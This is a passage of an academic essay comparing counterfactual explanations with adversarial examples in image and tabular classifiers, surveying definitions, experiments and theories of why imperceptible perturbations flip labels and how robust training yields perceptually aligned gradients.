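- A *contrastive explanation* presents an alternative in contrast to x, in a way a person can understand. A *counterfactual explanation* presents a counterfactual in a way a person can understand. An *adversarial example* is a depiction of an adversarial, and nobody has to understand it.

Two requirements separate counterfactuals from adversarials. Only an adversarial has to be misclassified, and only a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original image. An adversarial just has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) restates the first requirement in terms of what each one tells people about. A counterfactual explains the model and can be found using the model alone, but an adversarial reveals an error, which can only be identified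 by comparing the model with the world.

The main argument for the first requirement is based on a hypothetical perfect classifier, which gives the right answer for every input that has one. A search for the image closest to a handwritten 3 that this classifier labels differently might return a 9. The 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. Since this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two concepts cannot be the same.

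The argument is valid, but it assumes that an adversarial example must be a mistake, and some recent work does not. *Counterfactual Training* explicitly departs from Freiesleben on this point and uses the size of the change as its criterion instead. During training, it takes the most strongly altered counterfactual that still meets a size condition and reuses it as an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) contrasts the imperceptible noise that attacks often produce with semantically meaningful changes. The perfect-classifier argument still holds if "small" means "invisible", because an invisible change cannot alter what people would call the image, so a perfect classifier would not change its label. The argument fails under Vaeth and colleagues' definition, because unrealistic images may have no true label, and a perfect classifier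 could give those any label.

The nearest image to the 3 that the perfect classifier labels 9 may not be a clear 9. Some scrawls fall between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and experts would disagree about them. These scrawls have no true label, so the classifier can label them 9 without making a mistake, and they are closer to the 3 than a clear 9 is. Freiesleben's conclusion still holds, but the counterfactual in the example may be a scrawl from which a viewer would learn little about 9s.

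The argument is less useful for real classifiers. It shows that the two concepts differ, but they could still cover nearly the same images in practice. Freiesleben expects that, for complex image classifiers, the nearest images that change the prediction are mostly misclassified. If so, most counterfactuals for a photograph are also adversarial examples, and engineers cannot use a thought experiment about a hypothetical classifier to work out which ones are.

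Other definitions are stricter about the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) agrees that a perfect labelling function has no adversarial perturbations, but requires the altered image to keep the original's true label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires this too, and adds that the classifier must have labelled the original correctly. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat until people see a fox, and the classifier labels it "dog". Under Freiesleben's definition, this is an adversarial example if the change is within the budget, since "dog" is wrong. The stricter definitions exclude it because the true label has changed from "cat" to "fox".

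### What maximal closeness achieves

Freiesleben defends the second requirement by arguing that a more distant alternative can mislead people about what caused a decision. Suppose the nearest alternative to a rejected loan application has a higher income, and a more distant one has a higher income and a different gender. If gender has no effect on the decision, an applicant who sees only the more distant alternative will wrongly take gender for a cause.

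The reasoning holds for the l1 and l2 distances. Restoring any altered value in the nearest input that flips the label would bring that input closer to the original, and since no closer input flips the label, the original label would return. Every altered value is therefore needed, given the others. The reasoning fails for the l-infinity distance, which measures only the largest change, because restoring one value may leave that distance the same. The nearest input by this distance can therefore include changes that have no effect on the label.

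But to avoid naming false causes, it is enough to require that restoring any one of the altered values would undo the flip, which is a weaker requirement than choosing the nearest change. In the linear example with w = (3, 4) and a score of −5, the nearest l2 change is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. The change (0, 1.25) is a quarter longer, but it also reaches the boundary and meets the weaker requirement.

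Applied strictly, the requirement of maximal closeness would also rule out most of what researchers publish as counterfactuals. DeepFool overshoots the decision boundary by design, and gradient searches on neural networks often end in local minima. Freiesleben considers the closeness requirement the less important of the two and accepts that a looser search may still yield relevant explanations.

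In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) treat every adversarial example as a kind of algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision. They count any input as recourse if it is close enough to the original and the classifier labels it differently. They look for what they call non-adversarial recourse, in which the new label is also correct.

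### Four altered photographs of a cat

The definitions can be tested on four altered versions of one photograph of a cat. An ordinary classifier labels the original correctly but labels all four altered versions "dog". All four are within a generous limit on how much the image may change.

| Altered photograph | Freiesleben | Leemann and colleagues | Vaeth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest flip, with an invisible change | both counterfactual and adversarial | adversarial | adversarial, if the noise makes the image improbable |
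| Visible change, and people now see a dog | neither | non-adversarial recourse | counterfactual, if realistic |
| Visible change, but people still see a cat | adversarial | adversarial | counterfactual, if realistic |
| Visible change, and no true label | neither | recourse, but of neither kind until someone supplies a label | counterfactual, if realistic |

An image changed imperceptibly so that the classifier gives it a different label meets Freiesleben's definitions of both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. This is not a contradiction, because the definitions don't exclude each other, but it means that the standard case of an adversarial example is also the standard case of a counterfactual.

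The second photograph is the one most people would accept as an explanation, but by the strict definition it is not a counterfactual, because the invisible flip is closer to the original. It is still an alternative, so showing it beside the original can give a contrastive explanation. It could become a counterfactual if the distance measure or the set of permitted images changed so that no other flip was closer. Freiesleben holds that the choice of distance measure does not separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Yet that choice determines which image is the counterfactual, and so has a large effect on what a viewer would learn from it.

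In the third photograph, the change might be a longer muzzle. The classifier is wrong, so the image is an adversarial example, but it may also reveal something about the classifier. If a longer muzzle alone is enough for "dog" while people still see a cat, the classifier gives muzzles more weight than people do. Freiesleben summarizes adversarial examples as special cases of counterfactuals that the classifier gets wrong. This image is not the nearest alternative, so it fits that summary only under the looser idea of closeness that Leemann and colleagues adopt.

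The fourth photograph shows an animal that even experts disagree about. The classifier has not made a mistake, because the image has no correct label, so Freiesleben restricts adversarial examples to inputs that have a true label.

### Decisions that may have no true label

Photographs usually have a correct label that doesn't depend on the classifier, but it is harder to say whether loan and bail decisions have a correct answer of this kind. Browne and Swift distinguish a prediction, such as "this is a picture of a tennis ball", from a prescription, such as a refusal of credit. Anyone can check the prediction against the picture. They argue that a prescription creates a social fact, and they see no truth independent of the algorithm's decision. If they are right, no loan application can be an adversarial example, even one that lists invented pets.

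One possible standard is the later outcome. Leemann and colleagues use a credit dataset that records whether each homeowner fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, which is a fact about the borrower rather than the bank's decision. However, nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an altered application may describe a person who doesn't exist.

Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a different standard. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so they imagine a panel of human experts who see the algorithm's score and make the final decision, which serves as the true label. This standard provides a label wherever such a panel exists, although Browne and Swift could reply that the panel's decision is also a prescription. The standard gives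 a sensible result for the pets, since experts would presumably ignore them and the classifier would then be wrong.

More strangely, Freiesleben's definition excludes some lies about income. If an applicant falsely reports earning £45,000, and both the classifier and the experts would approve anyone who earned that much, the classifier's answer is correct for the altered record. The record is therefore not an adversarial example, although the applicant has cheated the bank. Misclassification depends on whether the label fits the record, even when the record is false about the applicant.

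Leemann and colleagues also tested whether attack methods produce more wrongly labelled results than recourse methods do. They simulated the experts with a program that takes a majority vote of the five most similar past cases, comparing only some of the features. They then trained a small neural network on the program's labels and ran three recourse methods and three attacks against it. If a change flipped the network's decision but not the program's, they made the change 10 per cent larger and tried again, up to five times, as an applicant might save more money and reapply.

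The counterfactual method DiCE, which produces a diverse set of counterfactuals, and projected gradient descent, the attack used in adversarial training, usually did best. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool also often did better than Wachter and colleagues' method. The attacks tended to make larger changes, which were more likely to convince the simulated experts. Freiesleben's two requirements therefore conflict, because requiring the nearest input that flips the classification makes a wrong label more likely.

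The choice of classifier usually mattered more than the distance function. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5 per cent, but the recourse became noticeably more adversarial. Adversarial training made it less adversarial, substantially so for law school admissions and to a smaller degree elsewhere. In all these tests, a program voting on chosen features stood in for the experts, so the results may not carry over to real loan officers. They do suggest that, for tabular data, a method's original purpose is a poor guide to whether the classifier mislabels its outputs.

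### True accounts and intelligible ones

Suppose two photographs of a cat look the same, but a classifier labels the first "cat" and the second "dog". If the first photograph had had the second's pixel values, its label would have been "dog". If the second is also the closest image in l2 distance that changes the label, every altered value was needed.

Wachter and colleagues take their idea of explanation from the theory of knowledge. On this view, q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p were q false. Such an explanation describes only S's beliefs, which need not match reality. In their example, S trusts someone for being a Capricorn, which is a bad reason for trust but still explains it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's answer can be explained even when it is wrong, and an adversarial example may reveal a bad reason on which the classifier relies.

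The colleague has still learned nothing about why the classifier labelled the first photograph a cat. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but never stops it from being an explanation. On that view, a list of 150,528 tiny pixel changes could still be an explanation. Freiesleben leans the same way in the 2022 thesis, where the audience helps determine which explanations are good but not what counts as an explanation. This fits poorly with the earlier definition, which requires a counterfactual explanation to be understandable to a person. That definition might exclude the invisible pixel changes altogether, while the thesis would count them as a bad explanation.

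Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, would drop the word "explanation" and ask whether a method gives people understanding. Páez draws on the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who define understanding something as being able to say correctly what would happen if things were different. By this standard, the two photographs give the engineer's colleague some understanding of the classifier's fragility, because the colleague can now predict that labels will sometimes change when nothing visible does. They give almost no understanding of how the classifier assigns the label "cat", because the colleague still cannot predict how it would label a cat with longer ears.

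Páez also counts the ability to game a system as a sign of understanding. An attacker who knows which patterns fool a classifier would show understanding in this sense, but one who only runs DeepFool might not, because the program computes the perturbation and the attacker need not be able to predict anything about the next image.

An explanation that is intelligible but false is no better. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) warns that explanations derived from a model's outputs may reflect artefacts of the explanation method and create an illusion of understanding. Altered images carry this risk even though the counterfactual statement itself is always true. If the classifier labels a dog-like version of the cat "dog", it would indeed have labelled the photograph "dog" had it looked like that, but the same holds for any picture with that label. Viewers infer something more specific,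 such as that the ears made the difference. This can be false, because the generator might have redrawn the ears while a faint change in the background flipped the label.

An explanation of the prediction therefore needs to be intelligible, and what people infer from it needs to be true. Researchers can partly test the inference about the ears by restoring the original ears, leaving everything else altered and running the classifier again. If it still outputs "dog", the change in prediction did not need the new ears, although they might have been enough to cause it on their own.

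## Why the nearest flipping image usually looks unchanged

Suppose a classifier's "cat" score leads its "dog" score by 4. If those are the only two classes, "cat" is about 98 per cent probable. The image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the average absolute gradient of the lead is 0.01 per value. A search now shifts every value by 1/255, a single step in a standard image file, always in the direction that favours "dog". If the scores are linear, the lead changes by

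150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

"Dog" is then ahead by 1.9 and about 87 per cent probable, and nobody can see a difference.

A visible change moves the image much farther from the original. Redrawing one of the cat's ears might alter a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, or 4,800 values, by 0.3 each. That is an l2 distance of about 20.8, compared with about 1.5 for the invisible change, so a search for the nearest flip finds the invisible change first. Random noise has much less effect because most of its contributions to the sum cancel. If each value moved up or down by 1/255 at random, the lead would typically shift by only about 0.015.

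The arithmetic shows how an invisible change can flip the classifier's prediction, but not why trained networks have gradients that allow it. Researchers disagree about the cause, and what we can learn about the classifier from such a change depends on which explanation is right.

### Linear scores

Goodfellow and colleagues think the main cause is that many small changes add up. If a linear score has n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, changing every input by ε can move the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear units to make them easier to train.

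The evidence for this assumption is that attacks based on it work. With a budget of 0.25, the fast gradient sign method made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86 to 90 per cent. Training on the attack's own images reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

If this account is right, the invisible change is a faithful description of the classifier, since it shows which way each pixel value pushes the score. But it is useless to a person because the flip comes from 150,528 tiny effects, none of which is the main reason.

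Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the change and the score stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once on images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. To misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits, the perturbation needed an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The test shows that a high pixel count is not enough to reduce the change needed per pixel, but it doesn't settle what happens with detailed photographs, because enlarging a digit adds little new detail.

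They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns a black right half grey at the decision boundary and then white, producing a real member of the other class. The nearest flip is a good counterfactual explanation here, even though the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

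*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow a different linear formula in each small region of pixel space. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the direction of the attack crossed significantly more regions than a random direction did. This rules out a single linear formula around each image. Small changes could still add up across many regions if their formulas had similar slopes, so this effect may be part of the explanation.

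### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin offer an alternative explanation based on the thinness of the data manifold. Training data only constrain where the decision boundary should cross the manifold. Away from the manifold, the boundary can tilt until it runs close alongside the data, with little effect on accuracy.

Two input values are enough to see how. Suppose the first value is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, while the second is almost always within 0.001 of zero for both. Classifier A uses the first value as its score, and classifier B uses the first value plus 100 times the second. For real animals the extra term is almost always below 0.1, so the two classifiers agree. But DeepFool's formula gives very different nearest flips for a cat at (−1, 0):

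| Classifier | Score | Nearest flip | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first value | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | first value + 100 × second value | about (0.0001, 0.01) | about 0.01 |

The change for A moves the cat towards the dogs. The change for B barely alters the informative value and shifts the other value to a level that no real animal has.

Tanay and Griffin give a similar calculation for bell-shaped data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the data. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on complicated solutions) let the boundary tilt to fit chance patterns in the training set. Strong regularisation brought it close to the boundary midway between the two class averages, for which adversarial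 examples are weakest. Some tilt can still be useful, because a direction with little variance may help to separate the classes.

An explanation based on B's nearest flip would be misleading. B is very sensitive to the second value, but that value barely affects how B classifies real cats. The flip shows how the classifier behaves where there are no data. Better regularisation might remove both the adversarial example and the obstacle to explanation.

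### Predictive patterns that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the invisible patterns are real evidence about the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a visible feature such as ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

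E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose y · f(x), which measures how well a feature agrees with the correct label, averages 0.8 for furriness, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.2. Furriness is robust because its average stays at or above 0.6. If a faint texture averages 0.3 but the attacker can change it by 2, its average can fall to −1.7, which strongly indicates the wrong class. The texture is then a useful feature on unaltered images, but not a robust one.

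In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. For each training image, they chose a target class and perturbed the image towards it within an l2 limit of 0.5, which averages little more than two brightness steps per value. They gave the altered image the target's label, so a photograph that people still saw as a cat might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

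In one version the target class was random, so the visible content did not predict the new label. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every cat image was labeled "deer" and every deer image "dog". A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would classify clean images of cats as deer. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

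| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 and about 11 per cent. The new networks never saw a correctly labelled photograph in the ordinary sense, but they learned to recognise cats from the faint patterns that had made the first network output "cat". Simple boundary tilting doesn't predict this, because a network trained on classifier B's flips would learn to use the second value, which is useless for classifying real animals.

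A companion experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and altered it until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. The new images mostly contained the features the robust network used. Ordinary training on them produced a classifier with 85.4 per cent clean accuracy and 48.2 per cent robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3 and 4.5 per cent for ordinary training on the original photographs. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or the training procedure.

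If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, as this account holds, an explanation showing only ears and muzzles leaves out part of what it uses to classify the image. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. They add that methods that force explanations to look natural hide features the network relies on. They propose changing the training so that the classifier relies on features people recognise.

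### Disputes over the relabelling experiment

Visible features could have leaked into the perturbations. An attack that pushes a cat towards "deer" might add a faint trace of ordinary deer features, and a new network could learn from thousands of such traces. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on clean photographs, so leakage explains some of the original result on that set, and possibly more than this simple test can detect. After training on the next-class set, it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The original experiment's lower figure, 43.7 per cent on the next-class set, is therefore the stronger evidence.

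*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. The search for them pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the true class. The resulting examples fooled the first network 99.3 per cent of the time but a freshly trained one only 1.7 per cent of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the fresh network 82.5 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with an l2 budget of 2.5. A network trained on standard adversarial examples reached 33.2 per cent accuracy on clean images, but one trained on the new examples reached 2.8 per cent. This second network had learned from the visible content instead, and it labelled 70.8 per cent of clean photographs as the class after the true one.

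A further test used images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels flipped its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early gave a robust network. The fragility here came from overfitting, since the data contained no fragile feature to learn.

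In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also change useful features. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation. The same photograph can have two invisible changes that flip the label, one that carries information about deer and one that exploits a quirk of a single network, and people can't tell them apart by looking. Neither experiment searched for the smallest such change, so they don't show which kind it is.

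Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how real the useful patterns are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of how well it did with a network trained on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of training, which weakens the idea that they are part of what makes a deer a deer. But an explanation of a classifier has to report the shortcuts it takes, and ordinary classifiers are trained with labels, which makes these shortcuts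 available to them.

People may also be able to detect some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once. But suppose "deer" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who activates each of those by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "deer", and can do the same at the next layer.

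Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, and found that the activity of more robust networks was easier to reconstruct. They interpret the relabelling experiment as showing that perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features. If so, it would be hard to extract an explanation from a perturbation, because most of the features in the perturbation would be related to deer only by sharing a direction.

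### How much of image space counts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains every possible input to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9, whether or not the input looks like anything recognizable.

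Nobody can list every image in the set, so researchers sample it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search takes a step along the gradient that raises the log-probability of "cat", moves any value outside the range back to 0 or 1, and repeats until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. The researchers used up to a million samples to estimate the set's dimension.

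Their main measure is the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in every other direction, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. Salvatore and colleagues compared the ratio for each confident set with the ratio for natural images of the same class.

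| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident set | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network's figure is a lower bound because the method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension rises. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

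CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions, so a class can be any piece of text. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as confident if its similarity to the text was at least 0.6. A real photograph typically scores only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The confident images for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those for a prompt of random letters. The set of confident images for the random letters had a dimension statistically indistinguishable from those for the meaningful prompts, so the dimension apparently has little to do with what the words mean.

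If the "dog" set fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a cat lies next to some part of it. Salvatore and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. The squared distance from a random image to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space includes a term of (D − d)/6, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. For images with 3,072 values, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one, compared with about 512 between two random images.

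They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks had confident sets of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them for that, and searches that started from noise had to travel further to reach those sets. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with the distances from noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

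Recognisable pictures appeared only where the dimension, measured by the participation ratio, was low. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples still looked like noise. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the searches produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 across classes, roughly 25 times the ratio for natural images.

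The comparison with people is less direct than these numbers make it seem. The figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, but people would also recognise a cat in a sketch or under heavy noise, so the human set must be larger. The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also harder for robust networks to reach. They are only 60 to 70 per cent confident on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95 per cent, so images that meet the threshold are more extreme for robust networks. That alone could shrink their sets and lengthen the searches. The gap between 10 and 3,060 is too large for either problem to explain away, but the correlation across the 18 networks may be weaker than it looks.

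A large confident set is compatible with the other causal accounts. Tilted boundaries would also produce large sets, since Classifier B's "dog" region includes points with almost any first value, provided the second is high enough. Salvatore and colleagues, however, note that the whole set is smaller in robust networks, which they think involves more than ignoring particular non-robust features. The set's makeup matters for explanation because nearly all the images that an ordinary network confidently calls a dog look like noise to people, and nothing in a search for the nearest one favors the exceptions.

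### Whether a better distance is enough

A different distance could in principle lead the search to flipping images that look visibly changed. The natural one to try first is Wachter and colleagues' weighted l1 distance, which worked well for law students' grades, because minimising it tends to change few values.

In the opening example, though, every gradient has the same size, so minimizing plain l1 distance favors neither a few large changes nor many small ones. Moving the lead by 5.9 takes a total change of 590, whether the search spreads it over 150,528 values or changes 590 values from one extreme to the other. When gradients differ, minimizing l1 distance favors changing the pixels with the steepest gradients, but those pixels need not form an ear.

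Even the sparsest change, the one-pixel attack that Su and colleagues published in 2019, doesn't explain a classifier's decision. According to Browne and Swift, changing a single pixel was enough in most cases to make a network choose at least one other class, but a viewer couldn't predict what the same dot would do to another photograph. Unhelpful flips therefore don't always come from many tiny changes adding up.

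Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, attribute such sparse attacks to amplification. A network multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another, so along some directions a small disturbance can grow exponentially with depth. They block this by penalising changes inside the network as well as changes to the pixels:

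min over x′ of (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

M(x′) is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so it is negative once the label has flipped. T is a target below zero, here −2. C_l(x) is the response of layer l to image x. The middle term, which sums over a chosen range of layers, is the perceptual loss. Its weight λ′ was 10,000, and λ was 1.

The resulting changes are still invisible, but they concentrate on the object and leave most of the background alone. To make them visible, Elliott and colleagues average the squared change over each pixel's colour values and blur the result to produce a heatmap. For a photograph of a butterfly among flowers, the heatmap highlights the butterfly.

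They measured this concentration on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A program kept the brightest parts of each heatmap, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with a box that marked the object. The result counted as a failure if the area the boxes shared was less than half the area they covered together. The table gives the share of failures for two ways of choosing the brightest parts. It includes Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method based on a network's late layers, for comparison.

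| Heatmap | Fixed threshold | Best of three threshold rules |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation without the perceptual loss | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Perturbation with the perceptual loss | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| The same, multiplied by the input gradient | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The best of the ten other methods Elliott and colleagues tested reached 0.44. The lead is small, and they chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 images of the same validation set, which may have inflated their results.

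The classifier may also rely on something other than the object. If it recognised butterflies by the flowers around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the flowers and fail a test of whether it finds the butterfly. The deletion test is more relevant, since it greys out pixels in order of their brightness on the heatmap, brightest first, and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. The perceptual loss improved the result from 0.10 to 0.07 (lower is better), the best of the methods compared. The heatmaps also faded when Elliott and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. The perceptual loss uses only the classifier's own layers, so no second model supplies knowledge of butterflies.

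Elliott and colleagues think the changes stay invisible because, even with amplification blocked, many slight changes to the object's pixels still add up to a new label. Later methods get visible changes by using robust networks as well as a new formula, either combining an l1.5 distance with a robust classifier or measuring distance in the features of robust networks. The perceptual loss by itself shows where a change would matter, but not what the change would be. A heatmap can highlight a cat's ears without showing whether they would have to be longer, darker or differently textured for the classifier to label the animal a dog.

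## How robust training changes a classifier's gradients

Following an ordinary classifier's input gradient towards "dog" makes a photograph of a cat grainier, but it still looks like a cat. With an adversarially trained classifier, the same steps tend to give the cat some of a dog's features. Researchers call an input gradient perceptually aligned when following it adds features that people recognise as belonging to the target class. The effect doesn't require a generative model, and adversarial training is not explicitly designed to produce gradients that make sense to people.

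### Gradients that draw the target class

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the nine-class Restricted ImageNet. The paper displayed the gradient of each network's loss as an image, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but traced edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

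"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also shows images made by following the gradient while allowing much larger changes than in training. One Restricted ImageNet network was trained with an l2 limit of 1, which is less than one brightness step per value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image. The new limit was 40, or about 26 steps per value. Images altered using ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original photographs, while those altered using robust networks could often pass for members of another class. Blending an original with one of these in varying proportions gave plausible images in between. The paper presents these results as pictures and doesn't report how often people agreed with the new label.

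Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate and edit images. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. To make a new image of a dog, they fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs of dogs and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then took 60 gradient steps towards "dog", staying within an l2 distance of 40 from the starting image on ImageNet. Randomly chosen samples were recognisable, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45 per cent accurate.

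Santurkar and colleagues also measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). To explain the discrepancy, the researchers sensibly suggest that the classifier behind the Inception Score may be overconfident about their images, which are essentially adversarial examples and often fool other classifiers too.

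For image editing, researchers trained classifiers on only two kinds of picture, such as horses and zebras, and followed the gradient to turn one kind into the other within a perturbation budget of 60. This changed colours, textures and stripes. The method failed with a classifier trained on an l-infinity budget, which seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. The failed edit is still useful as an explanation because it exposes this shortcut, which a generator that drew a convincing horse could have hidden.

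Some of the most striking pictures are not very close to their originals. For one set, Santurkar and colleagues allowed an l2 distance of up to 300, while an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart. These pictures can show what the classifier associates with a class, but a limit that large does almost nothing to keep them close to the photographs they are meant to explain.

### The same effect under randomized smoothing

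Adversarial training might have produced these gradients through some quirk of its own. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

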